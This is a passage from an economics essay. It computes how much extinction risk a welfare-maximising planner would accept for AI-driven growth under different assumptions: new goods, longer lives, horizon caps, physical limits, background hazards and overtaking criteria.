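Measured growth nevertheless falls. In Trammell's example, the supply of food grows 5% a year and the supply of established quartets grows 1%. Statisticians weight these rates by the share of spending on each good. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth, which is 1/(1 + x)², or 1/10,000 for food and 1/4 for quartets. Spending on food is therefore proportional to 99/10,000 and spending on quartets to 1/4, so food accounts for about 4% of the total. Measured growth is

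0.04 × 5% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 1.2%.

Growth keeps falling toward 1% as food becomes more abundant. If nobody had invented quartets, it would have stayed at 5% and measured output would eventually be far higher, but people would be worse off.

#### How fast would variety have to grow?

With N goods at equal prices, people divide their total consumption C evenly and have C/N of each. If every good has the same utility function as before, total utility is

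N × (C/N) / (1 + C/N) = CN/(C + N).

When C is much larger than N, this is close to N, so further gains have to come from new goods. When N is much larger than C, it is close to C, so people have more kinds of goods than they can afford. Over the long run, utility grows at the slower of the two rates. The discounted sum is therefore infinite if consumption and variety both grow at least as fast as the discount rate, which is 2% in the benchmark. If variety grows more slowly than the discount rate, the ceiling on utility still rises forever, but the sum is finite.

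The value-of-life ratio in this model is 1 + C/N, so a ratio of 6 means that people consume 5 units of each good today. Let c be consumption and n the number of goods, both as multiples of today's level. Scaling flow utility to 6 today gives

u = 36cn/(5c + n).

The ceiling is 7.2 if variety never changes, close to the benchmark's 7 for a curvature of 2, and it doubles if variety doubles. The table shows the extinction cutoffs when consumption grows 2% a year without AI and 10% with it.

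| Growth in variety without AI | Growth in variety with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 1% | 2% or more | any risk below 100% |

New goods hardly change how much risk the planner accepts if they arrive equally fast in both futures. But if AI speeds up their arrival by even half a percentage point a year, the planner accepts a much larger risk, even though people still tire of each good.

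One way to estimate how fast the variety of goods is growing is to use interest rates. New goods keep extra consumption valuable, so people who expect them have more reason to save. In Trammell's model, the interest rate equals the discount rate plus the curvature of utility in each good times the growth rate of consumption per good. If the interest rate is 4%, the discount rate 2% and the curvature 2, then consumption per good must be growing 1% a year. If total consumption is growing 2% a year, variety must be growing 1% a year too.

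An economist who ignored new goods would infer from the same numbers that curvature is 1. This may help explain why estimates of curvature disagree, since people's choices about risk at a given moment depend on the higher value of 2. It would also fit Hall's finding. If variety grows steadily, how much consumption growth responds to a change in the interest rate depends only on the curvature for each good, so a weak response is evidence that this curvature is high.

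#### Has the ceiling risen before?

Trammell and Jones try to measure past gains in well-being without assuming a fixed utility function. The value of a statistical life is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of an extra dollar. If economists know how fast the value of life is rising and how fast the value of a dollar is falling, they can work out how fast lifetime utility is growing:

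growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of life + ρ − interest rate.

From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose 6.0% a year in current dollars. Given an average interest rate of 4.7% and a discount rate of 1%, this implies that lifetime utility grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. The usual method, which applies a fixed utility function to consumption, gives only about a doubling. Trammell and Jones interpret the gap as a sign that new and better goods have raised the upper bound on utility.

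The evidence is fragile. Trammell and Jones calculate that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940 if the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills. Even their main estimate shows a decline of 0.5% a year since 1980, or about a fifth in total, in a period that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Part of that decline may come from the data, because the figures up to 1980 and the figure for 2024 come from different sources.

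New goods also don't always raise the upper bound on utility. A loaf of bread twice the usual size gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves wouldn't. Trammell's argument works only if the new goods are so different that no quantity of the old ones could replace them. Time may be another limit, since people who divide their waking hours among more and more goods have less time to enjoy each. Anyone using these models would then need to explain why adding a good still adds as much utility as before.

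#### Growth figures and welfare

If Trammell is right, the growth rate in the convergence condition is also less informative than it appears. Trammell describes an economy with an endless list of goods, each of which becomes free and unlimited at a later date than the one before. By the time a good reaches its singularity, people have moved most of their spending to newer, scarcer goods, so measured growth stays constant at 400% a year. Utility from each good is bounded, but total utility rises by the same amount every year without limit. At a discount rate of 2%, its discounted sum is finite, as it is with log utility and steady growth.

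In another of Trammell's examples, the growth rate is 5% divided by the number of goods people eventually invent. A future with ten goods is better than a future with one, but it grows 0.5% a year instead of 5%. A planner who ranked them by any fixed function of measured consumption, bounded or unbounded, would choose the worse one.

New goods could also affect how people's attitudes to risk change as they get richer. With a fixed set of goods, a year of life becomes worth more and more years of consumption, so people become more careful. In the model above, the ratio 1 + C/N rises only if consumption grows faster than variety. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* quotes an abstract by Trammell that makes the related point that standard models overstate how far growth will lead people to give up consumption for other things.

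### Longer lives

Longer life is a benefit that a ceiling on flow utility does not limit, because the ceiling applies to the value of each year and not to the number of years. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and the birth rate stays the same, as Jones supposes, life expectancy doubles to 200 years and the net discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. In the benchmark with a curvature of 2, the welfare sum with 10% growth is then

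7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458,

compared with 325 without AI. The extinction cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Almost all of this comes from lower mortality. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the cutoff would still be 26%. Adding infinite consumption would raise it only to 30%. Jones explains that mortality and extinction are "in the same units", since both determine how many years people live, whereas extra consumption adds less and less utility.

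| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The effect of longer lives on the cutoff depends largely on the birth rate. The planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, so longer lives raise the total only because they make the population larger. If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, the population would grow as before and the cutoff for a curvature of 2 would stay at 4.9%.

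Jones recognises that a constant birth rate makes the population grow faster forever, and offers an example that avoids this. In it, the same number of people are born each year, and everyone lives for a fixed time. Doubling that time doubles the population once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it. But the gain still comes from having more people alive.

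People who care only about their own lives would reach a similar conclusion without counting any extra people. Someone who discounts their future at 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying also has a combined discount rate of 2%. Halving their yearly risk of death lowers that rate to 1.5%, so they would accept the same 29% chance of immediate death in exchange for 10% growth and a longer life.

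Patience makes the planner more willing to take a risk for longer lives but less willing to take one for consumption alone. In Jones's calculations with less discounting, the net rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. For an AI that also brings a singularity, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 is then 91%, compared with 3.1% if the AI didn't reduce mortality.

At a net rate of 0.05%, a flow utility of 7 forever adds up to 7/0.0005 = 14,000, compared with about 1,230 without AI. If mortality fell further, from 0.5% to 0.45%, the net rate would be zero and the planner would accept any risk of extinction below 100%.

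## What if the count, or the growth, stops at some date?

A planner can make the total finite without putting a ceiling on utility. The simplest way is a horizon cap, a final date after which the planner stops counting, even if people are still alive and getting richer. Another is to count forever but assume that fast growth ends. The planner can also assume a background hazard, a yearly chance of extinction that exists with or without AI. All three are easy to confuse because they reduce how much the distant future adds to the total, but they rest on different assumptions and give different answers.

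The case that needs fixing is the benchmark economy with a curvature of 0.5, because its welfare sum is 400 without AI and infinite with it.

### A final date

If the planner stops counting after T years, the totals are

- without AI: 200(1 − e^(−0.02T)) + 200(1 − e^(−0.01T))
- with AI: 200(1 − e^(−0.02T)) + 66.7(e^(0.03T) − 1)

The first term comes from the constant 4 in flow utility and the second from 2√c. The table compares the resulting extinction cutoffs with those for log utility, where the sum is finite anyway.

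| Final date | Total without AI | Total with AI | Cutoff, γ = 0.5 | Cutoff, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 205 | 359 | 43% | 21% |
| 100 years | 299 | 1,445 | 79% | 29% |
| 200 years | 369 | 27,025 | 99% | 35% |
| 500 years | 399 | 218 million | 99.9998% | 36% |
| none | 400 | infinite | any risk below 100% | 36% |

With a curvature of 0.5, whether a planner adopts AI depends on the choice of date. With everything else unchanged, a planner who thinks AI carries a 60% risk of extinction rejects AI under a 50-year cap but adopts it under a 100-year cap.

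Modellers usually test a final date by moving it further away and seeing whether the results change. This works with log utility, where the cutoff settles at 36%. With a curvature of 0.5, the cutoff only appears to settle. It moves by little more than one percentage point when the date is extended from 200 to 500 years, but the lowest chance of survival that the planner accepts falls from 1 in 73 to about 1 in 550,000, and it keeps halving with every 23 years added. Moving the date further away therefore leads back to the result of the infinite sum, which the final date was supposed to avoid.

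A cap gives every outcome after the final date a value of zero, which implies that from then on a world full of people is no better than a world without any. Few people believe that about the year 2100 or any other year, so a cap makes sense only as an approximation to a longer sum. Nobody can forecast the economy a century ahead, but that is a poor reason to value later years at zero.

### What comes after the final date

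A terminal value repairs part of the damage. It is a single figure, V, for the value of everything after the final date, seen from that date. The planner discounts it and adds it to the running total:

W = total up to T + e^(−ρT) × V

With log utility and 10% growth, discounted utility over the first 50 years adds up to 256. Flow utility has by then risen from 6 to 11, so the terminal value V is 11/0.02 + 0.10/0.0004 = 800, or 294 after discounting. The total is 550, the same as without a cap, and any other final date would give the same total if its terminal value were calculated this way.

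With a curvature of 0.5, the correct terminal value is infinite if growth continues at 10% a year. A modeller who enters a finite value is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that growth eventually drops below 4% a year.

Applied models have final dates mainly because a computer cannot add up infinitely many years one by one. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) simulates a planner who divides the world's output each year between consumption, machinery, computers and AI research. It reports results for 80 years, but the planner maximises utility over 160 years, with no terminal value. A known final date causes investment to drop, and the extra 80 years keep that drop out of the reported results. *GATE* reports that longer horizons made a negligible difference.

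Their test is valid because their sum converges. The default curvature is 1.45, and the discount rate is 4.75% (5% minus 0.25% for population growth), so utility in year 160 has about one two-thousandth of the weight of utility today. Users can choose curvatures from 1 to 6, and all of them give a finite sum under steady growth. The same horizons would be arbitrary in the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5, because the cutoff there rises from 67% at 80 years to 96% at 160.

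Climate economists have more experience with long horizons. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) presents the latest version of DICE, a model used to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Its standard run covers 500 years. *The DICEModel Module* documents a version in another programming language that runs for 400 years. At DICE's discount rate of 1%, the extra century accounts for only about 1% of the total weight.

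The 2016 version of DICE prevents a drop in investment near the end by fixing the savings rate for the last 50 years at about 26% of output, the rate that would be best in the long run.

In DICE, the sum would be finite even without a final date, because productivity growth fades. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that this growth starts at about 1.7% a year and halves roughly every 96 years, so productivity can never rise more than about elevenfold. They use a curvature of 1.5, but with growth that fades like this, the sum would be finite at any curvature as long as the discount rate is positive.

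Some modellers use knowledge of the long run to shorten the horizon. *Decomposing the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Böhringer, Löschel and Rutherford, uses the "turnpike" property of the standard growth model, which is that optimal plans with different final dates stay close to the same long-run path for most of their length. A modeller who knows that path can describe what follows the final date without simulating it. But the method requires a long-run path whose remaining value is finite, and endless 10% growth with a curvature of 0.5 doesn't provide one.

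### When fast growth ends

Suppose AI brings 10% growth for 50 years, after which growth returns to 2%. At the end of the 50 years, consumption is 148 times today's level. The first 50 years contribute 359 and all later years contribute 970, for a total of about 1,328. The cutoff is 1 − 400/1,328, or 70%.

If consumption instead stays flat after year 50, the later years contribute 522, the total is 880 and the cutoff is 55%. The 50-year cap gave a cutoff of 43% because it left out those later years. People who lived through the burst would still be rich afterwards. In both cases, most of the benefit comes after growth has slowed.

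The length of the burst matters a great deal. If it lasts B years and 2% growth then resumes, the total is

W = 133 + 267e^(0.03B).

The cutoff is 43% for a burst of 25 years, 70% for 50 and 93% for 100. If consumption stays flat afterwards, a burst shorter than about 16 years isn't worth any risk, because steady 2% growth would do more good in the long run.

Faster growth might also end sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) presents AI as a technology that could speed up growth dramatically for a while. The faster the economy grew, the sooner it would exhaust the new possibilities and slow down. On this view, it is natural to assume that the total gain from AI is fixed, however quickly it arrives. The next table shows the cutoffs if growth returns to 2% once the full gain has arrived.

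| Rise in consumption during the burst | At 10% growth | At 30% growth | Immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| 100 times | 67% | 77% | 82% |
| 10,000 times | 91% | 97% | 98% |

The size of the gain matters more than its speed. In these cases, tripling the growth rate adds at most 11 percentage points, while raising the gain from tenfold to a hundredfold adds at least 27. For this planner, whether AI could bring growth of 30% a year is therefore less important than how rich people would be when that growth ended.

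### Physical limits

The Foundation for American Innovation's case that growth has to end is mainly economic, but there is a more general one from physics. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight, 8,700 times as much. If energy use grew in step with consumption at 10% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after 91 years and the entire output of the sun after about 306.

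Heat would cause trouble sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A hundredfold rise in energy use would release about 3.9 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. In DICE, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has the same heating effect and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Solar panels would add less heat, since much of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear fusion would add the full amount.

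The table gives the cutoffs if consumption rises in step with energy use and then stays at the limit. The same limit applies without AI, but the economy takes five times as long to reach it.

| Limit on energy use | Multiple of today's use | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 100 | 46 | 15 | 51% |
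| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,700 | 91 | 30 | 85% |
| The whole output of the sun | 19 trillion | 306 | 102 | 99.98% |

The cutoff is 51%, the same as when utility stopped rising at 100 times today's consumption. It makes no difference to the planner whether people cannot consume more or would gain nothing from doing so. But engineers and physicists can investigate a limit on consumption, because it is a claim about resources, whereas a limit on utility is a claim about what makes life good.

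More efficient technology could let consumption grow faster than energy use, but only for a time. *GATE* limits computing per dollar of hardware to about 100,000 times today's level, give or take a factor of 100, based partly on the minimum energy a chip can use per calculation. Its default limit for software is a further 10,000-fold improvement. Even if consumption rose by the full billionfold that the two limits together allow, 10% growth would last only 207 years.

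Matter also limits growth. After about 1,150 years of 10% growth, world consumption would be today's level multiplied by the number of atoms in the Earth.

Space travel would bring more energy and matter within reach, but not fast enough for endless 10% growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so people who set out in all directions could occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year a year. After t years, the sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so its growth rate is 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

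Any physical limit on growth makes the welfare sum finite, however distant the limit is. With the sun's output as the limit, the planner still adopts AI even if the chance of survival is only 1 in 4,000. Erdil and Besiroglu object that people who appeal to physical limits rarely show how much growth those limits allow. The objection is a good one for their question, whether AI could cause explosive growth this century, because growth of 30% a year could continue for 30 years before energy use matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But it doesn't affect whether the welfare sum is finite.

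The link between resources and well-being is the weakest part of the physical argument. A new medicine or a new kind of music may need hardly any extra energy, and if Trammell is right, new goods can raise utility even when more of the existing goods would not. But a finite amount of matter and energy can take only a finite number of distinguishable forms, so variety cannot grow forever unless resources do.

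### Growth without a final level

Growth does not have to stop completely for the sum to be finite. It is enough for consumption to grow no faster than a fixed power of time, such as t, t³ or t¹⁰⁰. If consumption is proportional to t^k, its growth rate is k/t, which eventually falls below any positive limit. The consumption term in flow utility is then proportional to t^p, where p = k(1 − γ), and for any p above zero its discounted sum is

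∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) t^p dt = Γ(p + 1)/ρ^(p+1).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole, so for p = 3 the sum is 3!/ρ⁴ = 6/ρ⁴. It is finite for every positive ρ, though it may be very large when ρ is small. So if resources grew with the cube of time, and consumption grew at most in proportion to them, the sum would be finite at every curvature and every positive discount rate.

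The Foundation for American Innovation expects the slowest kind of growth, with k equal to 1. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In 130 years of American data, he finds only one change in that amount, around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity. If that pattern holds, AI might raise the yearly amount again, but the percentage growth rate would still fall toward zero.

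In the benchmark, suppose consumption rises each year by 2% of today's level without AI and by 10% of today's level with it. Growth starts at the usual rates but then slows, so after a century with AI, consumption is only 11 times today's level, compared with 22,000 times under steady 10% growth. Total welfare is 338 without AI and 428 with it, so the cutoff is 21% even with a curvature of 0.5.

A resource in fixed supply can produce the same pattern. *GATE* has an optional setting for land or natural resources, with a weight in production of up to 0.3. Suppose the weight is 0.3, machines do all the work and technology has stopped improving. Output would eventually level off, because machines wear out and replacing them would absorb all the investment. If machines never wore out, reinvestment would make output grow roughly as t^2.3. The default weight is zero, which removes the limit imposed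 by the fixed resource.

An end to fast growth is the most credible of the three repairs as a claim about the world. Exponential growth in the use of any physical resource must end, and people can use evidence to debate when. But plausible dates range from decades to centuries away, and with a curvature of 0.5, the cutoff rises from about 50% to nearly 100% over that range.

### A danger that never goes away

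A constant background hazard, h, adds to the discount rate, so the totals in the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5 become

- without AI: 4/(0.02 + h) + 2/(0.01 + h)
- with AI: 4/(0.02 + h) + 2/(h − 0.03)

The second total is finite only if h is above 3% a year.

| Background hazard | Average survival | Total without AI | Total with AI | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 32 years | 127 | 2,078 | 94% |
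| 3.5% | 29 years | 117 | 473 | 75% |
| 4% | 25 years | 107 | 267 | 60% |
| 5% | 20 years | 90 | 157 | 42% |

These hazards are extremely high for risks unrelated to AI. At 3.5% a year, humanity has a 3% chance of lasting another century. A planner who believed this would have more urgent concerns than growth. At 4%, for example, removing the hazard would raise the total without AI from 107 to 400, which is more than the total could reach with AI if the hazard remained.

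The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, discounted future utility only because humanity might die out, a hazard it set at 0.1% a year. That rate implies an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century, but it is a thirtieth of what the benchmark needs. Adding it to the 2% discount rate raises the limit on growth only from 4% to 4.2%. The Review used log utility, so its sum was finite under steady growth despite the low rate.

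The hazard must also stay high forever for the expected sum to be finite. If it starts at 4% and halves every 50 years as people learn to control the dangers, humanity has about a 6% chance of never dying out, and with 10% growth the expected sum is infinite again. Even a hazard that fell from 4% to 2.9% and stayed there would be too low.

Ord points out that a falling hazard can make the expected length of the future infinite even if that length is certain to be finite. For example, a hazard of 1/(100 + t) starts at 1% a year and falls to 0.5% after a century, and it gives humanity a 100/(100 + t) chance of surviving t years. That chance approaches zero, so extinction is certain eventually. Yet the expected number of years before it happens is 240 if we count only the first thousand years, 462 for the first 10,000 and 691 for the first 100,000. Each further tenfold extension adds about 230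 years, without limit. For a planner who doesn't discount, this makes the expected sum infinite even if nobody ever gets richer.

Uncertainty about a constant hazard has a similar effect, because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to a hazard of 4% a year and a 10% probability to a hazard of 1%. If humanity survives for a century, the probability of the lower hazard rises to 69%, and the average hazard falls from 3.7% to 1.9%. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the average approaches the lowest plausible value in the long run, so the sum with 10% growth is finite only if the planner is certain that the hazard is above 3%.

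## Can two infinite futures be compared without totalling them?

A final date, an end to growth and a background hazard all make the welfare sum finite. A planner can instead leave the totals infinite and compare the two futures directly. Economists have had rules for this since the 1920s, and these rules can rank many futures that infinite totals cannot. But the planner is no more careful under these rules, and in the benchmark economy with a curvature of 0.5 would still accept any risk short of certain extinction.

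### Ramsey's shortfall from Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it goes on forever. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later well-being less weight, so total well-being would be infinite under any reasonable plan. He instead added up how far each year's well-being falls short of Bliss, his name for the highest level the economy can reach or approach. If the nation gets close to Bliss quickly enough, the shortfalls have a finite sum, and the best plan is the one with the smallest sum.

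That plan follows a simple rule:

saving × value of one more pound of spending = Bliss − current utility.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year would have a utility of 8 at Bliss. If it spends £200, its utility is 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and one more pound of spending would add 1/60. The family should save the other £300, because 300 multiplied by 1/60 equals the shortfall of 5. John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey an intuitive explanation. If the family saves one pound less in a year, it takes 1/300 of a year longer to reach Bliss. It therefore loses 1/300 of the shortfall, or 1/60, which equals the utility it gains by spending the pound. Ramsey admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

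The same method works in the benchmark economy with a curvature of 2 and no discounting. Flow utility is 7 − 1/c, so Bliss is 7 and each year's shortfall is 1/c. Over all time, the shortfalls add up to 1/0.02 = 50 without AI and 1/0.10 = 10 with it. Risk-free AI is therefore better by 40, or about 5.7 years of life at Bliss.

If humanity dies out, the shortfall is 7 in every later year, so the total is infinite. Any chance of extinction then makes the expected total infinite, so the planner takes no risk. But if consumption stays at today's level, the shortfall is 1 every year and the total is also infinite, so Ramsey's method cannot show that extinction is worse than stagnation.

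Ramsey's method also requires a Bliss to measure from, which neither log utility nor a curvature of 0.5 provides. Ramsey dismissed the possibility that enjoyment could rise without limit because he thought economic causes alone could never bring that about. He allowed that inventions might raise Bliss above the level that seems possible today, much as Trammell argues that new goods might. If inventions kept raising it forever, there would again be no fixed level to measure from.

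### Overtaking and catching up

In the 1960s, economists found that they could do without Bliss by measuring each future against the other. For any date T, let W(T) be the running total of well-being from today until T. The overtaking criterion ranks future A above future B if there is a date after which A's running total is always higher:

W_A(T) > W_B(T) for every T after some date.

The catching-up criterion is slightly more lenient. It ranks A at least as good as B if, for any ε above zero, however small, there is a date after which A's running total is never more than ε below B's. The two rules differ when the gap between the totals shrinks towards zero. Suppose A provides one unit of well-being in the first year and none afterwards, while B provides half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on. A's running total is always higher, so A overtakes B. Under the catching-up criterion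 they are equally good, because B's total approaches A's.

Von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965) used running totals to define the best growth plan when there is no final date. David Gale did the same in 1967, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* describes as among the first to extend Ramsey's model to many kinds of capital goods. Brock's *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (1970) derived the rule from general principles.

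Both criteria rank a flow utility of 7 forever above a flow utility of 6 forever, although both sums are infinite without discounting. If two futures are identical except that one has an extra unit of well-being in the first year, they also rank that future higher, because its running total stays one unit ahead.

Neither criterion can rank the following pair, in which good years alternate:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
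|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow utility in A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Flow utility in B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Running total in A | 7 | 13 | 21 | 27 | 35 |
| Running total in B | 6 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 34 |
| A's lead | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If the pattern continues, A and B keep exchanging the lead. Neither ever stays ahead, and the gap doesn't shrink.

A planner who discounts can apply the same rules to discounted utility. When two welfare sums are finite and different, the future with the larger sum eventually has the larger running total, so overtaking gives the same ranking as the sums.

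### Extinction gambles

AI is a gamble, so the planner has to compare expected running totals. With a probability δ of immediate extinction, the expected running total with AI is (1 − δ) × W(with AI, T), and the planner adopts AI if this is eventually higher than W(without AI, T) and stays higher. If the ratio of the two running totals settles down as T grows, the extinction cutoff is

δ* = 1 − lim W(without AI, T) / W(with AI, T), as T → ∞.

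With log utility and a 2% discount rate, the cutoff is again 36%. With a curvature of 0.5, the running total without AI approaches 400, while the total with AI grows without limit. The ratio of the first total to the second therefore approaches zero, so the cutoff is 100% and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If the horizon is capped, the cutoff approaches the same limit as the final date moves further away.

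Comparing running totals is more useful when both sums are infinite, as in the cells that Growiec and Prettner mark "not defined". If AI is free of risk, the running total with AI is always higher, so the planner has a reason to prefer AI that the infinite sums alone don't provide.

If the AI is risky, these cells get the same answer as the cells where only the sum with AI is infinite. Take the benchmark with a curvature of 0.5 and a discount rate of 1%. The running totals are

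- without AI: 400(1 − e^(−0.01T)) + 2T
- with AI: 400(1 − e^(−0.01T)) + 50(e^(0.04T) − 1)

Both running totals grow without limit, but the total without AI grows steadily while the total with AI grows exponentially. Even if AI carries a 90% risk of extinction, its expected total exceeds the total without AI after 114 years. At a risk of 99.9%, this takes 244 years. The total with AI also eventually becomes larger in all five of Growiec and Prettner's undefined cells for immediate extinction, because discounted utility grows faster with AI than without it.

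If AI instead brings a continuing yearly hazard, the overtaking criterion limits how large that hazard can be. When both sums are infinite, the future with AI ranks higher if the hazard is below (1 − γ) times the gain in growth, and lower if it is above. This threshold is exact, whereas it was only an approximation when the sums were finite.

A planner can also use running totals to choose between two options that both have some chance of fast growth. Suppose the benchmark planner, with a curvature of 0.5 and a 2% discount rate, thinks there is a 1% chance that growth will reach 10% with or without AI, and a further 3% chance that it will reach 10% only with AI. Otherwise growth is 2%. Both expected sums are infinite, but in the long run the expected running total is four times as high with AI as without it. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

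The 75% cutoff depends only on two small probabilities. It would be the same if they were 1 in a billion and 3 in a billion, and the far more likely case of 2% growth doesn't affect it. If the planner added a one-in-a-trillion chance of 12% growth that only AI could bring, the cutoff would jump to 100%.

The method also requires every running total to be finite. If consumption has such a fat upper tail that expected utility is infinite at even one date, the running totals are infinite from that date on, and comparing them is no easier than comparing the full sums.

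### A planner who doesn't discount

A planner who refuses to discount future welfare can also use overtaking. The table shows the benchmark cutoffs with a zero discount rate when the planner counts welfare only up to a given date, followed by the limit as that date moves later.

| Curvature γ | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 88% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
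| 1 | 24% | 36% | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0 |

With log utility, the running totals are 6T + 0.01T² without AI and 6T + 0.05T² with it. The T² terms come from growth and eventually far exceed the 6T terms, so the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 0.01/0.05 = 1/5. The 80% cutoff therefore depends only on the two growth rates. It would be the same if a year of life were worth 600 years of consumption instead of 6. It would also be the same if AI made the first thousand years miserable, because any finite loss becomes a negligible share of a total that grows without limit.

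With a curvature of 2, AI's advantage never exceeds 40, while the total at stake rises by about 7 every year. Any positive risk of extinction therefore outweighs the advantage eventually. A one-in-a-million risk does so after 5.7 million years, and a smaller risk takes longer.

All three limits follow the same rule. When both sums are infinite, the cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two flow utilities in the far future. If flow utility with AI settles at k times its level without AI, the cutoff is 1 − 1/k. In the table, k is 5 for log utility and 1 for a curvature of 2, and it grows without limit for a curvature of 0.5.

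Near-term gains stop affecting the planner's choice only when it involves a gamble. If both futures are certain, the overtaking criterion compares the gap between their running totals of welfare, so a gain in any single year can determine which future ranks higher. In a gamble, the chance of extinction multiplies the whole infinite total, so the planner weighs a finite gain against a fraction of infinite welfare.

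*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) describes two other ways to rank futures without discounting. The first compares long-run averages. At a curvature of 2, the average is 7 in both futures, so this method cannot rank one above the other, whereas overtaking ranks risk-free AI higher. The second, the patient limit, ranks A above B if A has the higher discounted sum at every sufficiently low discount rate. With log utility, it gives the same cutoff of 80%, since the cutoff rises towards that value as the discount rate falls, from 36% at a rate of 2% to 50% at 1% and 71% at 0.2%. With a curvature of 0.5, the sums become infinite before the rate gets low enough, so the patient limit gives no answer.

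### If AI multiplies well-being by a constant

In one special case, the discount rate makes no difference at all. Ord, in *Robust longterm comparisons*, supposes that a risky technology multiplies flow utility by the same factor k at every date. The total with the technology is then k times the total without it, and the gamble breaks even when (1 − δ) × k = 1. The cutoff is

δ* = 1 − 1/k,

or 50% if life becomes twice as good and 90% if it becomes ten times as good. The total itself cancels, along with everything that goes into it. The discount rate can be high or low, constant or changing. The population can follow any path, and humanity can face any pattern of later extinction risks, as long as the technology doesn't alter them.

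Ord was generalising from Jones's simple model, where the discount rate also cancels. Ord's derivation assumes a finite total. In a discussion below the article, a reader suggested using the ratio of running totals when the total is infinite. Ord agreed and pointed out that the ratio in this case equals k at every date, rather than only approaching it. The cutoff is therefore the same under any horizon cap or discount rate, and under overtaking.

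In the benchmark economy, growth multiplies flow utility by a factor that changes over time. With log utility, the factor starts at 1, reaches 1.6 after 50 years and approaches 5. With a curvature of 2, it peaks at 1.085 in year 19 and then falls back toward 1. The discount rate matters in these cases because it determines which years most influence the result. A lower rate gives later years more weight, so a planner with log utility accepts more risk because the factor is higher in those years, while a planner with a curvature of 2 accepts less because the factor is lower.

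Ord finds it "a little disconcerting" that a tenfold improvement in life could justify a 90% chance of extinction. Ord thinks part of the answer is that the most a person would pay for something is not a good price for it. Someone dying of thirst might give a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells water for a dollar. People who worry about extinction from AI mostly want developers to go more slowly and carefully. Ord argues that even a lengthy delay could be worthwhile if it reduces the risk a little.

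### Waiting for a safer AI

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on the discount rate, as Ord notes. But with a curvature of 0.5, overtaking gives an answer that doesn't. Suppose the planner can adopt a risky AI today or wait d years for a perfectly safe one, with 2% growth in the meantime and 10% growth afterwards. Waiting leaves consumption permanently lower by a factor of e^(−0.08d), so flow utility in the far future is lower by a factor of e^(−0.04d). The planner refuses to wait if the risk today is below

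1 − e^(−0.04d),

which is 3.9% for a delay of one year and 33% for ten years. This holds at any discount rate up to 5%, because both sums are then infinite. A planner with log utility and a 2% discount rate, whose sums are finite, would tolerate only 0.7% to avoid a one-year delay and 6.6% to avoid ten years.

With log utility and no discounting, overtaking has the opposite effect. A delay lowers flow utility by a fixed 0.08d, which becomes negligible as utility keeps rising. The planner would therefore wait a million years to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, but would accept a risk of almost 80% if the only alternative were never adopting AI.

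These two preferences can leave the planner without a best plan. If each extra year of research makes AI slightly safer, waiting another year is always better. But a planner who always waits never adopts AI, which is worse than adopting it today at any risk below 80%. Koopmans found the same problem in models of saving with a negative discount rate.

### Infinite totals of different sizes

Overtaking ranks futures without giving any of them a value. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord gives them values using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities as well as ordinary numbers.

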